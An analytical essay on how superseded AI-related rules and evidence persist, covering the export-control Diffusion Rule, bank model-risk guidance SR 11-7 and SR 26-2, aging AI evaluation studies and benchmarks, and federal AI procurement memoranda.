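The Diffusion Rule was still in effect although nobody enforced it, and on the GAO's reasoning the policy of not enforcing it had never validly taken effect. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule because it "remains legally in effect". The government has five years to bring an export case, so a company that shipped chips without a required license in June 2025 could in theory face a case until June 2030. Pillsbury acknowledged that such a company could argue it had relied on the press release. The Trump administration was unlikely to bring such a case, so the main risk came from a later administration.

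Non-enforcement is especially confusing when a rule grants permissions. Exporters can understand a promise not to punish them for ignoring a new license requirement. But the Diffusion Rule also contained exemptions, and the GAO observed that Commerce described the rule's rights, as well as its obligations, in the past tense, so an exporter that relied on an exemption still printed in the Code could not be sure that Commerce would honor it.

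Commerce could have avoided much of this by publishing a short rule postponing the May 15 deadline while it worked on a replacement. It would have had to send that rule to Congress too, but exporters could then have relied on the regulations instead of a press release.

### The rule that finally replaced it

Commerce nearly completed the rescission earlier. On February 26, 2026, it sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review, but withdrew it on March 13. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported the withdrawal but could find no reason for it. The same blog quoted the government's regulatory agenda, where BIS said it intended to "rescind portions" of the Diffusion Rule's changes. Officials were therefore planning a partial repeal, although the press release had announced the rescission without that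 limit.

Commerce made the formal change on November 19, 2026, in an interim final rule, which takes effect at once. Commerce is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and may still revise the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule removes most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights and some of the exemptions. It keeps the Advanced Compute Manufacturing exemption and the worldwide reach of a provision that applies US export controls to certain chips made abroad with American technology.

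Under the new rule, exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying company headquartered in the United States. They also need one if they know a data center will use the chips to provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

Because the rule does so many things, accounts of it differ widely. BIS (2026) presented it as a measure on remote access to chips, in a press release that did not mention the Diffusion Rule. Someone who had waited eighteen months for BIS to announce the repeal could have concluded from that release that it was still to come. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, also led with the new limits. By contrast, Gayed (2026), in an investment newsletter piece titled *Commerce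 Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, told readers that the Diffusion Rule was gone and that large American technology companies had won an exception. His headline omits the parts that Commerce kept, but it includes the Federal Register citation, so readers can check.

A policy paper can go wrong in either direction, depending on when its author wrote it.

| Statement in a policy paper | Written in June 2026 | Written in December 2026 |
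|---|---|---|
| "Commerce rescinded the Diffusion Rule in May 2025" | Wrong, because Commerce had only announced a plan | Still wrong, because the rescission came in November 2026 and was partial |
| "The Diffusion Rule controls exports of model weights" | Correct about the regulations, but misleading unless the author adds that Commerce does not enforce it | Wrong, because Commerce has removed that control |
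| "The Diffusion Rule is no longer in effect" | Right in practice but wrong in law | Right about most of the rule |

An author who copied any of these sentences from an older paper would have to check that it was still true. Even Pillsbury's advice, which was careful and correct in May 2026, was out of date for new shipments by November, though it may still matter for earlier ones.

### SR 11-7 and its successor

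Bank regulators handled the formalities much better. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the models banks use to make estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. The Federal Reserve called its version SR 11-7. The guidance advised banks to test a model before using it, have independent experts challenge it and review it at least once a year. None of this advice depended on a particular mathematical technique, and SR 11-7 became a popular template for governing AI, inside and outside banking.

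On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued a replacement, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) states that it "supersedes and replaces" SR 11-7, with no exception for any type of model. The OCC also rescinded its own version of the 2011 guidance, along with a booklet for examiners and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

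Most of this table's details about the older guidance come from *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned, since the guidance predates generative AI | Excluded |
| Definition of a model | A "quantitative method, system, or approach" that turns data into quantitative estimates | The same idea, but the method must be "complex"; simple arithmetic and most fixed-rule software do not count |
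| Size of bank | No threshold at first; the FDIC set one of $1 billion when it adopted the guidance in 2017 | "Most relevant" to banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Review of models | At least once a year | No fixed schedule |
| Models bought from vendors | Evidence from the vendor, independent validation and a contingency plan | Understand the model and monitor its results |
| Legal weight | Not binding, but phrased in terms of "supervisory expectations" | Not binding, and examiners will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it |

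The agencies wrote that the guidance may also be relevant to a bank below the $30 billion marker if it uses unusually many models or unusually complex ones. A $5 billion bank that makes thousands of online loans a day with its own machine-learning model might therefore need it, while a bank of the same size with a few standard models probably would not.

Under the narrower definition, a spreadsheet that adds up a bank's loans no longer counts as a model, and neither does a program that blocks every transfer above $10,000. Both texts cover a statistical formula for predicting defaults and a conventional machine-learning system for detecting fraud.

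SR 11-7 was never binding, so the change in legal weight is smaller than it looks. But banks had reason to treat it as binding. The GAO decision on the Diffusion Rule mentions two rulings, from 2019 and 2020, in which the GAO found that certain Federal Reserve supervisory letters had substantially affected banks by shaping how they operated. In SR 26-2, the agencies tried to prevent such pressure by promising not to criticize banks for noncompliance. They can still act against a bank that breaks the law or manages its models so badly that its practices are unsafe or unsound.

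### What the agencies left out

In a footnote, the agencies excluded generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) from SR 26-2, explaining that such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The cover letter did not mention the exclusion, so a reader who checked only that SR 26-2 had replaced SR 11-7 might reasonably assume that it covered everything SR 11-7 did.

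Under the same footnote, banks that use these systems are still expected to choose controls through their general risk management. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, similarly told bankers that regulators may find the technology too fast-moving for definitive guidance, but that banks still have to deal with its risks. Banks can therefore choose their own methods but get little help in choosing them. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* described bankers as having to sort out many of the questions about AI themselves.

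The boundary is also hard to apply when a bank combines different systems. Suppose a language model estimates a loan applicant's monthly income from their bank statements, and a conventional scoring model uses that figure to predict default. SR 26-2 covers the scoring model but not the language model. If the language model misreads $3,000 as $8,000, the scoring model may work perfectly and still lead the bank to approve a loan the applicant can't repay. The agencies list input quality as a source of model risk, so a bank following the guidance would still have a good reason to check the language model's figures.

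Examiners could not wait for new guidance and had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cited Reuters. In September, Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reported that the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, had published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners. A week later, Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reported that federal agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite.

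On November 4, more than six months after the new guidance appeared, the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners. The OCC describes it as "more applicable to generative and agentic" systems. The framework bases the level of risk on what a system could do if it failed, however simple its technology. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. SR 26-2's definition of a model would normally exclude that agent, both because it follows fixed rules and because it is agentic.

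The OCC's framework leaves gaps because it does not apply to banks supervised by the Federal Reserve or the FDIC and sets no expectations even for the banks the OCC supervises. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use the document to assess their own systems.

Broader guidance was supposed to begin with a request for information, in which agencies ask the public for evidence before deciding what to do. In April, OCC (2026) promised that the three agencies would issue one "in the near future", covering generative and agentic AI in particular. On July 9, the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. As of early December, almost eight months after the promise, the agencies do not appear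 to have issued it. Even after issuing it, they would still have to collect the responses and write the guidance.

### When is it a mistake to keep using SR 11-7?

The gap gives people a reason to keep citing SR 11-7, but the agencies withdrew that guidance for every kind of model, including those the new text excludes. CRA made this less clear when it wrote that the agencies were "replacing most of SR 11-7". Many of the old principles survive in SR 26-2, but a reader who took the phrase literally might think the rest of SR 11-7 still applied to generative AI.

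At least one agency has clearly used the new text since April. In its November framework, the OCC refers examiners to its version of SR 26-2 for conventional models and sets out separate considerations for generative and agentic ones. It is less clear how many other regulators and standards bodies have updated their references, partly because the old guidance has several names. The OCC called it Bulletin 2011-12 and the FDIC called it FIL-22-2017, so a search for "SR 11-7" would miss documents that use only those names.

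Such a citation may or may not be an oversight, depending on what the writer claims and why. In these invented examples, the same document supports one statement but not another.

| Use of SR 11-7 after April 17, 2026 | Assessment |
|---|---|
| A state agency writes that federal regulators expect annual reviews of credit models | An oversight, because the new guidance covers these models and sets no schedule |
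| A consultant writes that federal regulators expect banks to validate chatbots under SR 11-7 | A mistake, because no federal bank regulator now expects anyone to follow it |
| A standards body recommends SR 11-7's advice on vendors for generative AI, and explains that SR 26-2 excludes such systems | A deliberate choice, and a legitimate one |
| A 2024 contract requires a software vendor to follow SR 11-7 | The vendor probably still has to follow it, unless the contract provides for changes |

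A writer who deliberately chooses SR 11-7 should have a better reason than SR 26-2's exclusion of generative AI. SR 11-7 did not address generative AI either, and a bank can voluntarily apply SR 26-2's principles to an excluded system. SR 26-2 is also the better guide on some points. Suppose a bank tests its customer service assistant every January and the vendor replaces the underlying language model in March. Customers would then use an untested version for about ten months. SR 26-2 instead ties the timing of validation to how often and how extensively a model changes, so a bank that followed this principle would test the assistant again in March.

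SR 11-7 may be more useful than SR 26-2 on vendors, because it advised banks to have a contingency plan for losing a vendor's model and SR 26-2 does not explicitly recommend one. A bank whose assistant depends on a single AI developer needs such a plan, since the developer could withdraw the model or change it in ways the bank can't accept. Citing the 2011 guidance for that advice makes sense even though the agencies have rescinded it.

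Harker (2026) argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to check AI systems. That is a fair argument for borrowing old methods while new guidance is unavailable. But if examiners don't say they are borrowing them, a bank may not know which standard it has to satisfy, and rescinded guidance could again put the pressure on banks that the agencies tried to remove.

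### What a gap in the new text means

When a replacement leaves something out, what happens to the old text depends on whether it was binding and how much of it the replacement cancels. The Diffusion Rule was a regulation, so each part stayed in force until Commerce removed it, which is why the Advanced Compute Manufacturing exemption still applies. SR 11-7 was guidance, and the bank regulators canceled all of it, so a bank can now use it only as advice.

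Readers often can't tell from a summary whether a replaced document left legal duties in place. "Commerce replaced the Diffusion Rule" and "the Federal Reserve replaced SR 11-7" look alike, but only the Diffusion Rule left some in place. To find out, a reader has to check the exact words that cancel the old text and the scope of the new one.

Agencies could make this easier by stating what should happen to anything the replacement does not cover. BIS did this for some practical problems in November by giving certain shipments already on their way 30 days to arrive under the old terms, and data centers already serving the affected companies 90 days to get a license. The bank regulators could have told banks in one sentence whether they could keep using the 2011 principles for generative AI until new guidance arrived.

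A reasonable objection to such a sentence is that banks might treat even a temporary suggestion as a requirement, and the agencies might then leave it in place for years. An expiry date would reduce that risk, but the agencies have been slow to issue even their request for information, so a one-year limit might recreate the gap in April 2027.

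## How do old test results keep shaping decisions about AI?

A study that tests an AI model can become outdated without any announcement, whereas a bank can look up the day the Federal Reserve replaced SR 11-7. Developers release better models, but the study stays in its journal without a retraction or correction because its measurements may still be sound. A policy writer who cites it for what "AI" can do may therefore be wrong, with no warning in the study that it no longer describes the models people use.

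### From one model to "AI"

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) uses an imaginary study from 2026 to show how this could happen. Researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, on medical diagnosis, without web search or other tools. In their abstract, they conclude that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A journalist shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and clinical and policy documents then cite that version. Each writer reports the previous one fairly, but the abstract omits the model's name and settings, so later writers could find them only by reading the full paper.

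Gringras and Salahshoor found 18,574 papers, nearly all published between January 2022 and April 2026, that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested, and that the odds of this rose by about 23% a year. Only 18.4% of the full texts they could analyze gave the date of testing.

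They also found that the tested models trailed the best one available at the time by a median of 10.45 points on an index of AI capabilities, about a third more than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers gave no test date, so this figure depends on the assumption that testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may also be more careful to use current models, so the size of the usual gap remains uncertain.

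Gringras and Salahshoor tested whether papers with negative conclusions about AI rely on older models than other papers do, and found no clear difference. They did not rerun any of the studies, so they can't tell how many conclusions a newer model would reverse.

### Why trials often test old models

Policymakers tend to give randomized trials the most weight, and in medicine these trials have tested some of the oldest models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) analyzed 11,628 publications. The newest model named in a study was on average about four months old at publication in early 2023, and about 18 months old by mid-2026. Researchers' switch to newer models offset only 56% of the aging that would otherwise have occurred.

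The median randomized trial tested a model that was 21 months old, while the median preprint tested one that was three months old. In 62% of the trials, the developer had stopped updating the model's family, and half of the trials did not specify the model version.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the lag more to the choice of model than to the slowness of trials, because trials of model families still under development were no further behind than other studies. That comparison included only 22 trials and can't fully separate the two explanations, since a trial that starts with a current model and takes two years may end with a discontinued one. Vague names may also make the lag look longer than it is. Bin Tareaf and colleagues grouped "ChatGPT" with GPT-3.5, the model behind the original product, but a 2025 study that lists only "ChatGPT" may have used a newer model.

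### Iacono's audit of 40 studies

Model age is the time between a model's release and when a study that tested it appeared. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) calculated it for 40 studies that appeared between July 18, 2025, and July 17, 2026. If a study tested several models, Iacono used the newest, so a study could look current even if most of its results came from older models.

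The median model age was 281 days. It was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints. The remaining study, a laboratory's own report, had a model age of 49 days. Some quickly published studies still used old models. In three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026, the newest models were between 455 and 722 days old.

In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one tested model family already had a public successor. Only seven studies identified a model precisely, for example by a dated version number. Three studies reran some or all of their tests on a successor, and another added a newer model without presenting it as an update.

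These figures describe only the 40 studies, not AI research as a whole, because Iacono chose the studies to cover a wide range of subjects and publication types, without a fixed search procedure. Iacono coded every study alone, but the coding is public, so others can check it. Iacono produced the paper in two days, using an OpenAI model to help find studies and check calculations. All 40 studies tested an OpenAI system, which may partly reflect how Iacono searched.

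### Model age and claim currency

A study's model age doesn't determine its claim currency, meaning how well its conclusions still hold. Iacono illustrates this with two sentences about the same result. "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" will always be true if the researchers measured correctly, but "Large language models achieve 68%" may become false as soon as a better model appears. The second claim would then need updating, even though the experiment hasn't changed.

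Iacono proposes six practices for researchers:

1. State whether the main claim concerns one moment, current abilities, the behavior of a product, or people and institutions.
2. Record the exact model, the test dates, the settings and any tools the model could use.
3. When a journal accepts the paper, add a note on newer models and the conclusions they might affect.
4. If a claim is important and likely to change, choose a small set of cases in advance to rerun on a newer model.
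5. Keep the original analysis and publish any update as a separate, dated version.
6. Decide what will trigger the next update, and write results with their dates.

The second and sixth practices take almost no effort and would prevent the error in the imaginary diagnosis study. The fourth is harder to do well. Suppose a model answered 340 of 500 questions correctly (68%), and the researchers rerun 50 of the hardest on its successor. Because those 50 are harder than average, the researchers have to compare the new score with the old model's score on the same 50, not with 68%. If the old model solved 10 and the new one solves 35, the published conclusion clearly needs changing, but if the new one solves 13, the difference could be chance. Nobody has yet shown that such small reruns reliably predict the result of a full one, as Iacono acknowledges.

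### How quickly can a benchmark result change?

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar computer games, in March 2026. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal. The score reflects how efficiently they do this compared with people.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at launch | 0.50% | Not reported |
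| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The March score comes from Buntz's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%* (2026), and the July scores come from OpenAI. The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted ARC Prize's November figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The July and September rows aren't exactly comparable because the July tests used the public games and the September tests used a partly private set.

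The setup of a test matters almost as much as its date. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. In July, these changes nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. A policymaker who took its 13.3% in the standard setup as the limit of what it could do would have been misled, even though the result was new.

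| Sentence in a policy paper | Is it true in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| "In March 2026, every frontier model tested scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3" | Yes |
| "Frontier models score below 1% on ARC-AGI-3" | No |
| "AI cannot learn an unfamiliar game without instructions" | No |
| "AI needs more actions than people to finish a new game" | Not on this benchmark, where GPT-6 Astra needed fewer than the typical human player on 96% of levels in the adapted setup |
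| "A high score on ARC-AGI-3 does not prove human-level general intelligence" | Yes, as ARC Prize said at launch and repeated in September |
| "ARC-AGI-3 does not represent the complexity of real-world work" | Yes, because its games have fixed rules and goals |

Even ARC Prize did not foresee how quickly the fourth sentence would stop being true. Before the launch, it expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI.

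A benchmark's launch scores are an especially poor basis for lasting claims because designers often look for tasks that current models fail. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC-AGI series aims to measure the remaining gap between AI and human-level general intelligence, which the paper calls a "moving target". A near-zero score at launch therefore shows that the designers found such a gap, but not how long it will last.

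### SWE-bench Verified and OpenAI's safety policy

SWE-bench Verified measures whether AI can fix real problems in software, using 500 tasks from 12 open-source projects (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*). Developers routinely reported their models' scores after OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024. Iacono notes that reported scores rose from 33.2% for GPT-4o to 74.9% for GPT-5, though OpenAI tested the two models under different conditions.

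OpenAI stopped relying on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark on February 23, 2026, because it had found two problems that distort scores in opposite directions. It explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

Some of the tests rejected correct answers. OpenAI examined the 27.6% of the benchmark's tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them were faulty, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks (16%). A model that solved every task properly might score only about 84%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so an apparent slowdown in AI progress may have reflected the limits of the test.

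Some of the tasks and solutions were also in the models' training data, which could make their scores too high. A reader can't correct an old score just by adjusting for the faulty tests, because nobody knows how much of the score came from memorized solutions.

The policy involved is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which covers severe risks from the company's models. OpenAI described tracking progress in autonomous software engineering as an important part of the framework, and SWE-bench Verified had become a standard measure of that progress. In a later audit, OpenAI warned that flawed tests can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments developers make that a model is safe enough. OpenAI has not said that a particular safety decision went wrong because of the benchmark.

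In February 2026, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but the later audit estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. A company that had promptly updated its policy would have replaced one faulty test with another, possibly a worse one. OpenAI found faults in 16% of the older benchmark's tasks, but it examined only part of that benchmark, so the true share may be higher.

Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" beside its name, so readers see the warning before the scores. Epoch AI also says it significantly upgraded its testing software in February 2026, so the same model may score differently before and after the upgrade.

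### Can chatbots help novices with biology?

Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, cited no experiment for its concern that AI could help non-experts develop biological weapons, and little experimental evidence existed at the time. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) lists three early studies with human participants, one by Soice and colleagues in 2023 and two by other teams in 2024. These mostly examined whether people could plan procedures or find information, which required no laboratory work.

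From June to August 2025, Hong and colleagues had 153 people with little laboratory experience spend up to 39 four-hour sessions on laboratory tasks that model the steps for producing a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with certain safety filters turned off. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

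So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which is why "AI does not help novices make viruses" would be a poor summary of its result. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

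Another study that appeared the same month seems to contradict this one, but both can be right, because solving biology problems on a computer is a different skill from keeping cells alive. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices such problems and reported that those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate. That figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a little more than threefold. A policy paper that cited only one of the two studies would mislead readers, however recent the evidence.

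Before February 2026, a policy writer had good reason to use the early text-based studies, since the only published laboratory experiments were small or short. A writer who uses them today to predict laboratory performance should at least mention Hong and colleagues' trial. That trial is also becoming outdated, because participants first got access to GPT-5 on day 28, more than halfway through, and developers have since released several generations of models. Hong and colleagues anticipated this, warning that biosecurity policy "cannot be a static determination based on current models".

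### Did AI slow programmers down?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in 2025 that experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. According to the software developer Willison, METR recruited 16 programmers who worked on their own open-source projects, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

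METR (2026) published an update on February 24, 2026, about a second experiment with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The original programmers now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less, but both results were also compatible with no benefit. METR considered the data unreliable because some programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had left out tasks they didn't want to do without it, probably the ones where AI would have helped most. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up by then, but it could not tell how much.

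People soon overstated the update too. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, described posts that cited it as proof of an 18% productivity boost. Someone trying to correct the old slowdown figure could easily have repeated the 18% figure instead.

METR's later evidence comes from a survey and an estimate based on code output rather than a trial. In the May survey, METR (2026) found that people thought AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR asked. They also estimated an increase of 1.3 times for March 2025, when the original trial was measuring a slowdown. Both results could be true, since the survey asked about value and the trial measured speed, but the contrast is a reason for caution. In July, Kwa (2026) of METR estimated from the amount of code written at Anthropic that AI had more than doubled its researchers'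 output. This assumed that the new code was as good as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the estimate.

| When a policy paper was written | What METR's evidence supported |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | AI slowed one group of experienced programmers by about 19% |
| March 2026 | The slowdown had probably ended, but the size of any gain was unknown |
| August 2026 | Many users reported large gains, which no METR trial had confirmed |

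Nobody appears to have counted the government documents that repeat the 19% figure, so its effect on policy is unknown. Its use in research is easier to document. Hong and colleagues cited the 2025 trial on February 18, 2026, in a paper that also made recommendations for biosecurity policy. METR published its update six days later, so they had no newer result to cite. They used the trial only to show that experiments with people can contradict benchmarks, a point the update did not affect.

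### Which findings age slowly?

The METR trial's finding of a 19% slowdown was out of date within about a year, but its finding that programmers misjudged their own speed is still useful because it concerns people more than a particular model. METR still warns that self-reported gains can be unreliable, and its staff, who know the earlier result, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the May survey.

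Iacono expects findings about trust, learning and institutions to last longer than scores and rankings. Suppose a study from 2024 found that nurses rarely questioned an AI system's advice when they were short of time. The finding would probably still apply to a more accurate model, because the nurses would still be short of time. It might stop applying if the hospital bought a system that prompted nurses to record their own judgment first. It is harder to predict how long findings about the kinds of mistakes models make will last, since a newer model may make fewer mistakes overall but still fail in the same way.

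Claims about what AI can't do usually go out of date faster than claims about what it can do. A leading model today can probably pass any fair test that a 2024 model passed, but a 2024 model's failure is only weak evidence that today's models would fail. Refusals are an exception because a developer can make a model more or less willing to answer dangerous questions, so an old test of its safeguards may overstate or understate how often it refuses now.

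A simple age limit on evidence would therefore do harm. A government that ignored every study with a model age above six months would reject more than half of the journal articles in Iacono's sample and most of the medical trials that Bin Tareaf and colleagues examined. Much of what remained would be preprints and reports from AI developers, who have an interest in the results.

A decision may also concern an older model that is still in use. A hospital that bought a diagnostic assistant in 2024, for example, may still be running the same version. For a regulator investigating that hospital, a careful 2024 trial of that version is better evidence than last week's test of its successor.

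## How does old guidance persist in government purchasing?

An agency that keeps an old AI system usually keeps its contract for that system too. The contract may run for years and can keep requiring the supplier to follow guidance that the government has since replaced. Text from old guidance can enter a contract at several points in the purchase. After the award, most changes go through the contracting officer, who has the authority to sign and amend the contract.

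| Stage | Where old guidance can enter | Who could update it |
|---|---|---|
| Market research | Notes on which standards suppliers follow | The staff planning the purchase |
| Template | Standard clauses that an agency reuses | The agency's purchasing policy office |
| Solicitation (the request for bids) | The requirements that bidders price | The contracting officer, by amending it |
| Award | The signed contract and its dated clauses | The buyer and supplier together |
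| Renewal | An option to continue on the existing terms | The contracting officer, who can ask for changes first |

Changes are easiest before the award, because the officer can amend the solicitation and let bidders adjust their prices. After the award, the supplier usually has to agree to any change.

Old guidance persists mainly through contract templates, since one outdated clause can spread to hundreds of contracts. The Department of Commerce (2025) told its officers to stop putting one such clause in new contracts by January 15, 2026. The clause protected whistleblowers under the 2009 economic stimulus law, so it had been a standard clause for almost 17 years. Each officer could decide whether to enforce or amend it in contracts already signed.

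The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the federal government, has tried to clear out old text more systematically. In a supplement on a different rule change, it required contracting offices to review their templates. In a broader rewrite of its purchasing rules, GSA (2026) also ordered its offices to cancel, within 60 days, any mandatory purchasing policy that its central policy office had not issued.

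Purchasing officers may keep old habits even after their templates change. GovWin IQ's *Is the FAR Overhaul Creating Contractor Compliance Traps?* reports that lawyers at Covington warned officers could keep relying on practices the government has removed from its main purchasing regulation, if they find those practices useful. A supplier might then satisfy one officer but not another under a similar contract.

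### The federal memoranda

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, tells federal agencies how to use and buy AI. Its memoranda bind agencies, but they apply to suppliers only through contracts. In March 2024, under Biden, OMB issued M-24-10 on using AI, and that September it issued M-24-18 on buying it.

OMB replaced two of its AI memos on April 3, 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) "rescinds and replaces" M-24-10, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22) does the same to M-24-18.

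ML Strategies, a consulting firm, noted that OMB had replaced a system of several risk levels with a single "high-impact" category. It covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency that uses such a system has to:

- test it before use;
- write an impact assessment;
- monitor its performance;
- train the staff who operate it;
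- provide human oversight;
- offer people a way to appeal;
- collect feedback from users and the public.

The annual reporting requirements for agencies' AI systems also changed. FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting* compared the old and new questions.

| | 2024 rules | 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| AI that needs extra safeguards | "Rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting" | "High-impact" |
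| Deadline for the safeguards | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |
| Reports cover testing before use and independent review | Yes | Yes |
| Reports cover notice to the people affected and their right to opt out | Yes | No |
| Reports cover differences in performance between demographic groups | Yes | No |

Agencies also kept their Chief AI Officers, although a fact sheet that MeriTalk quoted recast them as "change agents and AI advocates".

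The White House (2025) quoted an official as saying that "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" had slowed agencies' adoption of AI. The complaint was about cost and delay, and OMB kept much of the old system. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* stresses the similarities in its title. So a writer who still cites M-24-10 for the advice to test AI before using it is citing a superseded document for a rule that roughly still holds. Citing it as proof that agencies must report on opt-outs would also get the current rule wrong.

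In a footnote to M-25-21, OMB also encouraged agencies to keep following their own AI principles if these don't conflict with the new memorandum. An unedited agency policy from 2024 can therefore still be valid. Agencies have to publish compliance plans every two years until 2036, including plans for updating such principles, which gives them a regular occasion to check for conflicts.

### Contracts already signed

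M-25-22 covers only AI contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, 180 days after the memorandum, and older contracts that the agency uses an option to renew or extend after that date.

OMB had canceled M-24-18 in April and its replacement's purchasing rules had not yet taken effect, so a solicitation issued in July 2025 came under neither memorandum's rules. M-24-18's rules had also started after a delay, and they applied to new solicitations for only eleven days, beginning March 23, 2025.

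OMB's December 2025 memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04) requires contracts for large language models to include two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Agencies should add these terms to existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before they use an option to extend. The memorandum expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

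The length of a contract can therefore decide which rules ever reach it, as these invented examples show.

| Contract for a language model | When M-25-22 applies | Latest date for M-26-04's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Solicited in July 2025, first option in October 2026 | October 2026 | October 2026 |
| Solicited in July 2025, first option in October 2028 | October 2028 | None, if the memorandum has expired by then |
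| Solicited in January 2026 | From the start | From the start |

The second agency could amend its contract earlier, but it could argue that this was impracticable. Hickok (2026) criticized M-26-04 for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts and for letting suppliers evaluate themselves.

M-25-21, by contrast, covers AI that agencies already use. If a high-impact system doesn't meet the minimum practices, the agency must stop using it or obtain a waiver. So an agency's duties can change while its supplier's stay the same. Suppose a benefits office bought a fraud-detection system in 2023 and now has to describe the system's training data in an impact assessment. If the contract doesn't require the supplier to provide that information, the supplier can refuse or charge for it. Under OMB's rules, an agency that can't access the model directly may test it by submitting queries and checking the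 answers, but that won't reveal what data the supplier used.

M-25-22 also advises agencies to decide in advance what would make them stop using an AI system, such as changes in cost, agency needs, the supplier's requirements or the model's performance. It doesn't mention withdrawal of the guidance the agency used to choose the system, although that would be a sensible reason to review the choice.

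### Do agencies still cite the 2024 documents?

Nobody appears to have counted the federal solicitations and contracts that still cite M-24-10, M-24-18 or Executive Order 14110. Perhaps few cite M-24-18, because it applied so briefly. M-24-10 lasted about a year, so old references are more likely to appear in agency policies from 2024.

Counting the contracts that cite superseded guidance has also become harder. FedScoop reported that agencies are no longer asked for contract identification numbers in their annual reports on AI, though they are now asked for the supplier's name. A researcher who wanted to know which guidance a system's contract cites would first have to identify the contract.

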